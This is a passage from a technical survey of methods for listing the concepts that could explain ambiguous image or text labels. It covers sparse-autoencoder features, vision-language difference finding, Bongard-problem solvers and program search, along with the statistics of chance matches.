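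The experiments used three real datasets: pairs of Upworthy headlines labeled by which got more clicks, Yelp restaurant reviews labeled by rating, and speeches in the US Congress labeled by party. Training sets ranged from 8,800 to 200,000 texts. Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a network to predict the label through a narrow layer and has a language model name that layer's units. HypoGeniC shows a language model labeled examples and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were statistically significant on held-out texts in a regression that included all 20.

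| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

On the Congress data, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while NLParam took 15 hours and cost about $70 on less than a fifth of the speeches. With thousands of held-out texts, even a weak hypothesis can be statistically significant. One of the 15 significant Congress hypotheses, about economic growth, had an S of only 0.01 on its own.

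The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". This feature is probably spurious. Republicans held the majority in that Congress, so they ran its proceedings and used more procedural language. A party classifier trained on these speeches could partly be detecting which party ran the chamber, and a person could notice this from the list.

In a separate experiment, Movva and colleagues chose the right answers themselves, so they could measure coverage. They labeled a Wikipedia article "yes" if it belonged to any of five topics and had each method generate five hypotheses. HypotheSAEs recovered two topics exactly, including episodes of *The Simpsons*. Its other three hypotheses were too narrow or too broad. For example, it proposed New York State highways when the topic was roads across the Northeast. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall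 and has a maximum of 1, was 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for each of the other methods. The experiment used about 8,000 training articles, far more than a small labeled dataset has.

The selection step also causes a problem for ambiguous data. Lasso selects a set of features that predict the label together, so two features that carry the same information are redundant. If "tank" and "sunny" match on every labeled picture, lasso keeps the feature with the larger activations, which needs a smaller weight, and drops the other. A method for listing candidates has to score each feature separately, so that two equally good fits both stay on the list.

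*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the same step in another way, by selecting features while accounting for variables that the researcher names. A user who already suspected the weather could look for other features that predict the label. But if the weather alone separates the tank pictures from the others, the other features have nothing left to predict.

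### SAE features in photographs

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs can find visual concepts that nobody has specified. They used DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, which divides each picture into 256 patches and produces an embedding for each patch. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the embeddings of ImageNet pictures. For each of the 150 classes of object and surface labeled in another image collection, ADE20K, they then looked for the single feature that best detected it. They counted a class as covered if that feature had an average precision of at least 0.3, where 1 means that it ranks every patch showing the class above every patch that doesn't.

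| Method | Classes covered |
|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 2.6% |
| Principal component analysis | 7.9% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization | 7.9% |
| Basic SAE | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka top-k SAE | 57.6% |

A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct the embedding from just the first part of its dictionary, which encourages the early features to be general. The SAEs had many more features to choose from than two of the other methods, but this does not explain their whole advantage, because k-means also had 16,384 clusters and did worst. Even the best SAE left 42% of these mostly everyday classes without a feature that met a modest standard. With Perception Encoder, another vision model trained on images and text like CLIP, only 9.2% of the classes had such a feature, so the choice of pretrained model can matter more than the choice of SAE.

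The study closest to a listing task used *Heliconius* butterflies, a genus in which two species have evolved to look almost identical. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 butterfly images and ranked each feature by how well its strongest activation in a picture separated two subspecies, using only the subspecies labels. A butterfly expert on the team then examined the top five features for each of three lookalike pairs. The top feature always corresponded to a trait that biologists already use to tell the pair apart, such as the position of a red patch on the forewing. In total, three to five of the five features for each pair corresponded to such traits, so several recognizable features fit the same labels.

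*ConceptScope* deals more directly with spurious features. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, trained an SAE on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet pictures and had GPT-4o name the features. For each class in a labeled dataset, the method then sorts the features into three groups:

- A **target** concept is one that CLIP needs to recognize the class. The method blanks out the parts of a picture where the feature is active and measures how much less similar the picture becomes to the class name. It also keeps only those parts and measures how much of the similarity remains. It combines the two measures and labels unusually high scores as targets.
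- A **context** concept is any other concept in the pictures.
- A **bias** concept is a context concept whose average activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above the average for context concepts.

About 75% of the ImageNet pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, so Choi and Lim treat the beach as a bias feature and the shell as a target feature. They also found that "bridegroom" is associated with East Asian settings and "ice skating rink" with New York City. In a test on datasets with known biases, they took the ten pictures that most strongly activated the suspected bias features and checked how many showed the true spurious attribute. All of them did on Waterbirds and CelebA, a result two earlier methods also achieved. On the harder NICO++, 73% to 74% did, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

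The step that separates targets from biases needs the name of the class. The method would probably treat sunshine as a bias if the user typed "tank", and tanks as a bias if the user typed "sunny day". By typing the name, the user has already said which concept they meant. Someone who has only pictures and labels can still use the features, but has to judge which ones are targets.

SAE features also detected attributes better than image captions did across six annotated datasets, with an average F1 of 0.72 against 0.58 for the better captioning model. The comparison favored the SAE, because Choi and Lim used labeled training pictures to choose the best feature and threshold for each attribute and did no such tuning for the captions. The SAE scored lowest on facial emotions (0.55) and textures (0.57), which Choi and Lim attribute to the limits of what CLIP represents.

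### Which features does the classifier use?

A feature can fit the labels without having any effect on a classifier trained on them. To look for an effect, Choi and Lim sorted test pictures by how strongly they showed the target and bias concepts. Across 34 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the target was, lower still when only the bias was, and lowest when neither was. The drop when the bias concept is weak suggests that many classifiers rely on it, although pictures with unusual backgrounds may also be harder for other reasons.

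Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look inside the network instead, using cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs whose features reconstruct the computation a network performs across its layers. They measure the connection between two features by multiplying one's outgoing direction by the other's incoming weights, then adjusting for how often the two are active together. The resulting map of which concepts feed into which is called a concept circuit. When they disabled the ten concepts with the strongest connections to each of 50 ImageNet classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. Disabling random concepts did not lower it, so the map identifies concepts that matter to the network.

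To find spurious features, the method flags concepts that feed strongly into a class but seldom appear with it in pictures from three large datasets. For an ImageNet classifier, this turned up graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird" without anyone having to suggest them in advance. Earlier researchers had also found both. However, Chen, Li and Peng give only these two classes as examples and don't report the overall accuracy of the discoveries. The method also needs many pictures of the class from other sources, information that a small confounded dataset lacks.

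They also used the circuits to correct a classifier. On Waterbirds, they disabled features that appeared in the circuit for only one kind of background, and accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%. The same procedure with an ordinary SAE reached 53%. Accuracy on landbirds over land fell slightly, from 98% to 95%. The comparison covers only the two groups with land backgrounds. Without results for landbirds over water, we can't tell whether the corrected classifier predicts "waterbird" too often. This stage also required someone to divide the training pictures by background first, so the rival concept had to be known already.

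### Known and unknown concepts

Other researchers have found SAEs disappointing. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks on text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained one classifier on a language model's own embeddings and another on the SAE features derived from them. The SAE classifiers did no better overall, including when labels were scarce, noisy or unbalanced. Wu and colleagues ran another large test, covering 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods outperformed the SAE. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would make SAEs a lower priority.

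Peng and colleagues reply that these tests all start from a known concept. The researcher picks a concept such as "basketball player", collects examples and builds a detector. An SAE is at a disadvantage in such tests because its features are computed from the embedding and cannot contain more information than the embedding does. In hypothesis generation, the task is to find the concept. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks. A linear head can detect surprise, but only after someone has thought of surprise as a possibility.

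This distinction suits ambiguous labels well. The owner of the tank photographs knows what sunshine is but has not thought of it. An SAE can supply "sunny" as a candidate, and a linear head on the full embedding can then detect it. Several of the people who make the argument also developed HypotheSAEs, and their main evidence comes from that method and one study of how language models work internally. Still, the negative results do not contradict the argument, because none of those tests involved producing a list of concepts.

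Peng and colleagues also argue that discovery can tolerate unreliable features, because someone can test a concept named from a feature directly on the data and reject it if it fails. This test removes wrong candidates from the list but can't add missing ones. If the "tank" feature stays inactive on some tanks, the selection step may pass over it, and no one will test "tank" as a candidate. Poor detection therefore matters more for small datasets than their argument implies. A feature that misses a third of cases still predicts the label well with 100,000 labeled texts, but with five labeled tanks, one miss can remove it from the list.

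### Testing the features themselves

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how many features SAEs miss by testing them on artificial embeddings whose true features were known. They built embeddings of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were much more common than others, as in real data. Four types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the embeddings. The top-k type recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, and nearly all of these were the most common ones. When every direction was equally common, top-k recovered 99.9%.

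This agrees with Beattie and colleagues' finding that, in pictures of fish, the SAE was better at recovering body parts that filled more patches. Reconstruction error is an average, so a rare feature contributes little to it. A concept that rarely appears in the SAE's training data is therefore likely to be missing from the dictionary, even if the pretrained model represents it. A later section covers SAEs designed for rare concepts.

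Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary SAEs with restricted versions, in which part of the network had to stay at or near random values. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found meaningful features, the restricted versions should do much worse.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
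| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of naming features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In one restricted version, each feature's direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8. If the 73,728 starting directions were spread evenly through the 2,304-dimensional embedding, the feature closest to any given direction would start at a cosine similarity of about 0.09 to it. That feature could then move to about 0.67. So these SAEs could learn something, but could not match a direction closely. The result is a stronger reason to distrust the tests than to conclude that ordinary SAE features are meaningless, but a feature with a clear name may still not be a unit that the network uses.

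This problem matters less for listing candidates than for explaining a network, because "sunny" is a useful suggestion if it fits the labels, wherever it came from. But the problem is serious for anyone who treats the dictionary as a complete inventory.

SAEs also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large dictionary for a language model, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. But Choi and Lim found that their overall scores barely changed across four training runs. These results are compatible because two dictionaries can be about equally good at finding beaches while dividing other scenes differently. So a user who trained a second SAE might get a different list from the same labels. Combining lists from several runs would improve coverage, and candidates that appear repeatedly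 would deserve more trust.

Another failure, feature absorption, happens because SAEs are trained to activate few features at a time. Suppose an SAE has a general "tank" feature and a specific one for a particular model of tank. Every picture of that model should activate both. The SAE can activate one fewer feature by adding the "tank" direction to the specific feature and leaving the general one off. The general feature then appears to detect tanks but misses some for no apparent reason. Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, found it in features for the first letter of a word, where a feature for words starting with "s" failed to activate on some of them. If the "tank" feature misses one of five labeled tanks in this way, it no longer matches all the labels.

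There is also no agreed way to measure whether people will understand a feature. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe each visual feature from captions of picture patches, then predict from the description how active the feature would be elsewhere. They scored each feature by how accurate the predictions were. In a small survey, these scores correlated at 0.62 with scores from human participants, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The scores did not correlate strongly with any standard measure, such as reconstruction quality, so a user cannot rely on those measures to choose a readable SAE.

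*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features with concepts that people have marked in pictures, which avoids some of this. The ADE20K and ConceptScope results above also come from such comparisons, and they show that SAEs contain usable features for many named concepts, with clear gaps. These comparisons cannot measure how well an SAE covers concepts that nobody thought to annotate.

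### Ten labels and 16,384 features

The experiments above on real labels used thousands of examples. With only ten examples, many features may fit the labels by luck, as the first section showed for a smaller inventory. If each of 16,384 features is active on a random half of all pictures, about 32 should match the ten labels or their exact reverse by luck. With twenty labels, the expected number is about 0.03.

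SAE features are usually much rarer than that, which changes the result. If a feature is active on a share p of pictures, the probability that it is active on all five positive examples and none of the five negative ones is p⁵(1 − p)⁵. It is equally likely to be active on all five negative examples and none of the positive ones.

| Share of pictures that activate each feature | Expected accidental matches, 5 positive and 5 negative | Expected accidental matches, 10 positive and 10 negative |
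|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.000003 | practically 0 |

If a feature is active on 1% of pictures and matches all ten labels, the match is almost certainly not a coincidence. "Tank" might be such a feature. "Sunny" is active on a large share of outdoor pictures, so with ten labels it is hard to distinguish from features that match by chance. Listing how often each candidate is active in ordinary pictures would help a person judge how seriously to take it.

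The best matching rule is also more lenient for rare features than for common ones. If the "tank" feature is active on 80% of tank pictures, it will be active on all five labeled ones only 33% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the chance of a match to 74%. Under this looser rule, the expected number of accidental matches is still below 0.001 for features active on 1% of pictures, but it is 96 for features active on half of all pictures, even without counting reverse matches.

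The way a method summarizes a picture can undo this advantage. The best SAE in the ADE20K test kept 64 features active per patch, or 0.4% of the dictionary. But a picture has 256 patches, and taking each feature's highest value across them makes it active on many more pictures. If a method then ranks pictures by that value, as in the butterfly experiment, the cutoff can go anywhere. A feature with random, continuously varying values perfectly separates five positives from five negatives with probability 2/252, so about 130 of the 16,384 features would do so by chance. With ten of each, the expected number is 0.18. The butterfly study had far more pictures than this, but someone with ten labels could not safely rely on its ranking.

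HypotheSAEs deals with luck by testing names on held-out data, which someone with ten labels can't spare. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends generating a large number of hypotheses and then applying formal statistical tests designed for large numbers. One such method is the knockoff filter, which the statisticians Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are mistakes:

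1. For each feature, generate an artificial copy, or knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but are made without looking at the labels.
2. Fit one model to the originals and copies together, and compute W = |weight of the original| − |weight of its copy| for each feature.
3. Choose the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most q, the error rate the user will accept.
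4. Select the features with W ≥ t.

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of clear losers is an estimate of how many useless features are among the clear winners. Testing each feature on its own would also select "blue sky" just because it often appears with "sunny". The knockoff filter counts a feature as useful only if it helps predict the label when all the other features are known, so it can remove features like "blue sky" without a separate set of labels.

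That definition fails on fully confounded data. If "tank" and "sunny" always occur together, neither helps once the other is known, so both count as useless. The copy of "tank" must also be identical to "sunny" to have the right correlations. That makes it identical to "tank" itself, so there is no reason for the original to get more weight than its copy. A correct procedure could then select neither of the two concepts that the user most needs to see. Estimating the correlations from broader pictures would separate the two features, but the filter's guarantee requires the labeled pictures to follow the same pattern as the broader ones, and they do not.

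A variant of the filter tests groups of features together. It could find that the group containing "tank" and "sunny" predicts the label without choosing between the two, which would show the ambiguity directly. But because of the 1 in the threshold formula, the filter must select either no groups or at least 1/q of them, where q is the error rate. At an error rate of 10%, the minimum is ten groups, so if the group containing "tank" and "sunny" were the only one that predicted the label, the filter would select nothing.

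## Can vision-language models state the possible concepts in words?

An SAE produces features that still need names, while other methods start with words. A model that can describe pictures and judge how well a phrase fits a picture could generate candidates that a person can read immediately, such as "contains a tank" and "taken on a sunny day".

### Proposing differences and checking them

Most of these methods compare two groups of pictures. For an ambiguous dataset, these would be the positive and negative examples.

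1. Take a sample from each group and have a captioning model describe every picture in it.
2. Give the captions to a language model and ask how the groups differ.
3. Score each proposed difference on all the pictures, usually by the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the picture and its embedding of the phrase.
4. Keep the phrases whose scores separate the groups.

Bias-to-Text, or B2T (2024), was an early method that tried to explain a classifier's mistakes. According to *CUBIC* (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025), B2T extracted keywords from the captions of misclassified pictures, then used CLIP to check that each keyword was closer to those pictures than to the correctly classified ones. B2T therefore needs the classifier to make some mistakes, and on fully confounded data it may make none.

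VisDiff, also from 2024, can compare any two sets of pictures. *RadDiff* (2026) adapts it to X-rays and other medical scans and shows its language model 20 random images from each set. A difference that holds in those 40 images may not hold in thousands, so the method needs the scoring step. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies the same two stages to driving scenes and scores each phrase by its AUROC, the probability that a random picture from one set matches the phrase better than a random picture from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

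On the tank photographs, "a tank" and "a sunny day" should both score close to 1 and stay on the list, whereas the lasso step in HypotheSAEs would drop one as redundant. But the scoring step can only score phrases that the language model has proposed. If the captions read "a tank at the edge of a forest" and never mention the weather, the language model is unlikely to propose "sunny".

*LatentDiff* (2026) tries to reduce such omissions by combining a list drawn from SAE features with one drawn from captions of the few pictures that best distinguish the two datasets. The lists have different gaps, but both depend on the same pretrained embeddings.

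### Screening a large vocabulary

CUBIC doesn't need a proposer. Méndez and colleagues took about 160,000 phrases from a large collection of image captions and compared every one with a linear head trained on frozen CLIP features. If n is the direction in which the head's score rises fastest and t is CLIP's text embedding, the score of a phrase C is

cos(n, t("person, C") − t("person")).

The word "person" applies to every picture in the dataset, so subtracting its embedding leaves the change that C makes. The cosine measures how far that change points toward one class or the other.

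Ranking words by their cosine with a head can separate two concepts that the head has blended. In the two-number embedding where Project and Probe mixed shape and color, the best head pointed along (0.894, 0.447), "square" along (1, 0) and "red" along (0.6, 0.8). Both words have a cosine of 0.894 with the head, so both would appear at the top of the list. The method assumes that CLIP's text directions match its image directions, which is only roughly true. On fully confounded Waterbirds, the phrase for a water background scored only 0.133, and it still scored 0.045 when the background was unrelated to the label, so the ranking is more useful to a user than the score itself.

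Méndez and colleagues tested CUBIC on 12 versions of Waterbirds and more than 4,000 versions of CelebA, with spurious features of varying strength. The table shows how often the top phrases included the feature with the largest measured effect on the head when neither method was given a list of suspected features.

| Dataset | Method | Top phrase | Top five phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | B2T | 33.3% | 62.5% |
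| Waterbirds | CUBIC | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| CelebA | B2T | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| CelebA | CUBIC | 21.3% | 37.3% |

The Waterbirds percentages are consistent with 24 cases (12 datasets with two classes each), which would mean the methods differ by one or two cases. The gain on CelebA is much more reliable, but a person reading five phrases would still miss the main spurious feature most of the time. The phrases can also be odd. CUBIC's strongest phrases for water backgrounds included "presidential yacht", "iceberg lake" and "cloudy beach", and a reader has to notice what these have in common.

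CUBIC's last step removes phrases related to the class name, so that "spectacles" doesn't count as a bias in a classifier for glasses. Like ConceptScope's, this step needs the class name, so someone with ambiguous labels should skip it.

A large vocabulary also produces more chance matches. With five positive and five negative pictures, about 1,270 of 160,000 randomly scored phrases would separate the groups perfectly, compared with about 1.7 phrases if there were ten pictures in each group. Real phrases overlap in meaning, so chance matches would tend to cluster, and a cluster can look like a real pattern. A language model that proposes a dozen plausible differences avoids most of these matches, but it can also leave out a concept that the large vocabulary contains.

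### Which words matter to a trained model?

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) tried to find the concepts that a trained model actually uses, not just those that fit the labels. They studied models that take pictures and text as input and answer in text.

1. Use a CLIP-style model to score a set of pictures, typically a few hundred, against about 20,000 common English words and some medical terms.
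2. For each word, find the direction in the studied model's internal activations that best predicts those scores.
3. Measure how much the log-probability of an answer, such as "malignant", changes as the activations move in that direction.
4. Repeat this on resampled sets of the same pictures, and keep the words whose average effect differs significantly from zero.

The significance test in the last step is weaker than it looks because it treats the repeated runs as independent, so even a tiny effect becomes significant with enough runs.

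A test on artificial images provides better evidence. Janizek and colleagues trained models on images in which a spurious feature, such as an object's color, usually appeared with one answer, then examined the models on images in which it appeared with the opposite answer. Their method found the direction of the feature's true effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a baseline that only correlated CLIP's word scores with the model's answers.

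The baseline is closer to the right tool for finding out what a set of labels could mean. It reports features that occur with the answers in the given images, including those the model ignores, and a list of candidate concepts needs those too. Visual Concept Ranking is more useful afterwards, for checking which candidate a trained model uses.

The method also uncovered shortcuts in medical images. When OpenFlamingo, a small open model, judged photographs of skin lesions, "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) were among the words that pushed it toward "malignant". The pictures that matched these words best showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy, not tattoos or bleeding. Janizek and colleagues then drew ink dots on generated pictures of skin. As they had predicted from their analysis, the dots made "malignant" more likely on darker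 skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but on lighter skin only when the prompt had no examples.

Even though the words were inaccurate, the researchers could use them to find the relevant pictures. Similarly, in chest X-rays, "wiring" turned out to refer to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The method failed on position, where its scores for "left" and "right", or "top" and "bottom", did not correspond to the features' real effects.

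### Counting what the captions mention

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected associations in a vision-language model. It captions every picture in a collection, has a language model extract objects and descriptions of at most two words, and merges synonyms. It then ranks the pictures by how well they match a query such as "person", and reports anything that captions mention unusually often or rarely among the top matches. With one model, pictures of smiling people were overrepresented among the top matches for "good".

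The same count would work on positive and negative examples, and Parent and colleagues show why the captions don't have to be accurate. Suppose the captioner mentions an object in a share α of the pictures that contain it and a share β of those that don't. If the object's true frequency differs by Δ between two sets of pictures, the expected difference in mentions is

(α − β)Δ.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 10 points. The observed difference has the right sign as long as α is larger than β.

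The proof assumes that α and β are the same in both sets, which may fail for exactly the concepts that make the labels ambiguous. Suppose every tank photograph is sunny, but the captions mostly describe the tank and mention the sun only 20% of the time. Half of the empty forest pictures are also sunny, and with no tank to describe, the captioner mentions the sun in 60% of those. Sunshine then appears in 20% of the tank captions and 30% of the forest captions, so it looks like a sign of "no tank". Asking about the weather separately for every picture would avoid this, but someone would first have to think of weather as a possible concept.

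Parent and colleagues also tested whether the things they found could predict which pictures a CLIP model would rank in the top 5% for a query. The table gives the AUROC for predictions using 2 or 16 of them, and for the best baseline. The baselines were adapted from other methods.

| Query | SPELUNKA, 2 | Best baseline, 2 | SPELUNKA, 16 | Best baseline, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewelry | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
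| Person | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| TV | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Face | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

SPELUNKA averaged 0.93 across all the queries with 16 features. The comparison favors it somewhat, because it selects features by how much their frequency differs in the top matches, which is close to what the test measures, while some of the baselines were designed to explain classification errors. Repeating the analysis on a second collection of faces gave the same direction for 14 of the 15 associations that could be compared, which is better evidence that the associations come from the models and not from one dataset.

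Very short lists are risky, since two features were barely better than chance in the jewelry result. SPELUNKA ignores anything that appears in fewer than ten captions, so it would need a different rule for a dataset of ten pictures.

### Six pictures against six

Bongard problems are the closest standard test of finding a concept from a few examples. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published them in 1970. Each has six drawings that follow a rule and six that don't, and the solver has to state the rule, such as "triangles" versus "quadrilaterals". *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Tobiasch et al., 2025) tested vision-language models and people on them. On 99 of the problems, the average person solved about 47, the five best people averaged about 63, and OpenAI's o1 solved 43.

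Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, built a system that proposes and checks rules for these problems. A vision-language model generates 12 rules, six when given the solutions to the three preceding problems and six when given the solutions to three random ones. The system then tests each rule by trying to write a short program that sorts the drawings by that rule. If no program sorts at least 90% of the training drawings correctly, the model classifies the drawings itself, reasoning in words.

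| System | Problems solved, out of 99 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 |
| GPT-4o with proposals and checking | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44 |
| Average person | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with proposals and checking | 51 |

Checking helped both models, though a gain of seven problems out of 99 is modest. Programs did better than verbal reasoning on spatial relations but worse on broader concepts. In one failure, the rule was a triangle on the concave side of an arc. The model could recognize triangles and concavity in other problems, but it never proposed the combination, so the checker could not select the correct rule.

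Some of these solutions may have been in the models' training data. Langenfeld and colleagues tested for this by swapping the positive and negative drawings, which hardly changed Claude's accuracy (83.5% before and 83.8% after). But in that test Claude was given the rule and sorted drawings by it, so the result is little evidence about whether it remembered the answers when it had to find the rule itself.

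Newer benchmarks use problems that the models can't have memorized. *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) turns Bongard's abstract rules into 5,400 problems with realistic generated images. The best of four open models picked the right rule from two options 91% of the time and from 16 options 57% of the time. It placed a new image on the correct side only 50% of the time, which is chance, and 57% of the time when it worked from captions.

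The same model also did better when the example images were more varied, choosing the right rule from 16 options in 62% of the problems with the most varied images and 50% of those with the most similar. Pawlonka and colleagues suggest a reason that also applies to ambiguous labels: if several trees illustrate "vertical", the images also fit "nature" and "green".

Training on such problems helps. In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) used it to raise an open model's accuracy at choosing the right rule from 64% to 85% for familiar rules, and from 38% to 66% for new combinations of them. They also took precautions against ambiguity that people who label a small dataset rarely take. For a rule with two conditions, some negative images satisfy only one of them, and their program rejects any problem that can be solved by simply counting objects or colors.

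Most of the models in these studies are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their failures don't establish what current models can't do. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 81.1 on visual logical reasoning, compared with 87.0 for people and 67.5 for the next-best model. In September 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6 at 95% or higher on its abstract puzzles, many of which require inferring a rule from a few colored grids. A model this capable may well find a rule that fits twelve pictures, but a user with ambiguous labels also needs it to mention the other rules that fit.

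### Searching for every rule that fits

Program search is one way to find the possible concepts. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model only for perception. The model lists relevant objects, properties and actions, then records which of them each picture contains. An ordinary search program then searches combinations of these, built with "and", "or", "not" and counts, for the one that best reproduces the labels. The table shows accuracy on new pictures, where chance is 50%.

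| Dataset | InternVL3-8B alone | With programs | Qwen3-VL-30B alone | With programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-HOI (people using objects) | 60.5% | 77.7% | 69.0% | 74.5% |
| Bongard-OpenWorld (everyday scenes) | 59.2% | 67.5% | 68.5% | 66.3% |
| Bongard-RWR (abstract rules in photographs) | 47.2% | 53.9% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| COCOLogic (logical rules in photographs) | 71.5% | 81.0% | 73.9% | 79.1% |
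| CLEVR-Hans3 (artificial scenes) | 48.3% | 74.4% | 50.0% | 66.1% |

Programs also helped a stronger model. GPT-5 scored 65.0% on CLEVR-Hans3 with extended reasoning alone and 70.0% with less reasoning plus program search, though each figure comes from a single run. Wüst and colleagues attribute the one result in the table where programs did worse, on Bongard-OpenWorld, to mislabeled examples. A program that fits every label also fits the wrong ones, which a loosely worded rule can ignore. A method for listing candidate concepts should therefore allow for an occasional labeling mistake.

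When several programs fit equally well, the search returns the most probable one. It favors terms that are common in positive examples and rare in negative ones, weighting each term by

(share of positives with the term) × (share of pictures with the term that are positive).

For the sixteen objects with four labels, "red" and "square" each get a weight of 1 × 1 = 1, while "large" gets ½ × ½ = ¼. Because "red" and "square" tie, the search has to pick one. With a small change, it could list the candidate concepts by returning all the programs that fit instead of only the one it picks.

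Results on CLEVR-Hans3 show how a person could use such a list. Qwen3's programs sometimes relied on the colors red and gold. Inspecting the pictures confirmed that these were probably shortcuts, and removing them from the available terms raised accuracy by 13.3%. InternVL3 listed "small" and "large" as possible properties but often left them out when describing individual pictures, so the search couldn't use them. After Wüst and colleagues added a function to query each object's size directly, accuracy reached 96%.

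### Does asking again produce a different answer?

A simpler approach is to ask a model for the rule several times and collect the different answers. The best evidence comes from text and code, not images. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three coding models task descriptions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They treated two programs as the same interpretation if the programs gave the same output on every test input.

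On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, all ten samples were indistinguishable for 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. With 25 samples, this was still true of 24% to 62%. One exercise, ambiguous even in its original wording, asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the intended answer was the largest whole number.

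The models sometimes agreed on the intended meaning, but for 23% to 55% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, they settled on a single wrong one. A system that asks the user a question only when the samples disagree won't ask about these tasks. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, such questions raised accuracy on the ambiguous exercises from 36% to 51%, well short of the 76% it reached with the original descriptions. For 23% of the exercises, the system returned a wrong program without asking anything.

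Drawing more samples helps, but slowly. If a model gives a certain interpretation 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. A user needs about 300 samples to be 95% confident that the unseen interpretations have a combined probability below 1%.

Models that look at pictures may behave differently, but ten identical answers would still be poor evidence that the labels have only one meaning. Showing the model a different sample of pictures each time, as VisDiff does, won't help much with fully confounded data, because every sample contains the same confound. Once the model has answered "sunny", it might work better to ask for another rule that fits every label but disagrees with "sunny" on some other picture. This is D-BAT's idea expressed in words. An experiment like Richter and Papadakis's could test this request on pictures with two known concepts by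 counting how often the model names both.

### What words add and what they leave out

A person can quickly reject a concept stated as a phrase, such as "sunny", without knowing anything about embeddings. A person or another model can also check whether the phrase applies to new pictures, and a person can correct it, for instance by changing "tank" to "tank with its turret visible". None of this is possible with a linear head or an SAE feature until someone has worked out what it responds to.

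However, a phrase can seem more precise than it is. One Bongard problem contrasts elongated shapes with compact ones. Two people can agree on the word "elongated" and still disagree about whether it describes an oval. Langenfeld and colleagues' programs must fit a numerical cutoff to the examples, but a range of cutoffs would sort a dozen drawings equally well, so the labels don't determine exactly where the boundary lies.

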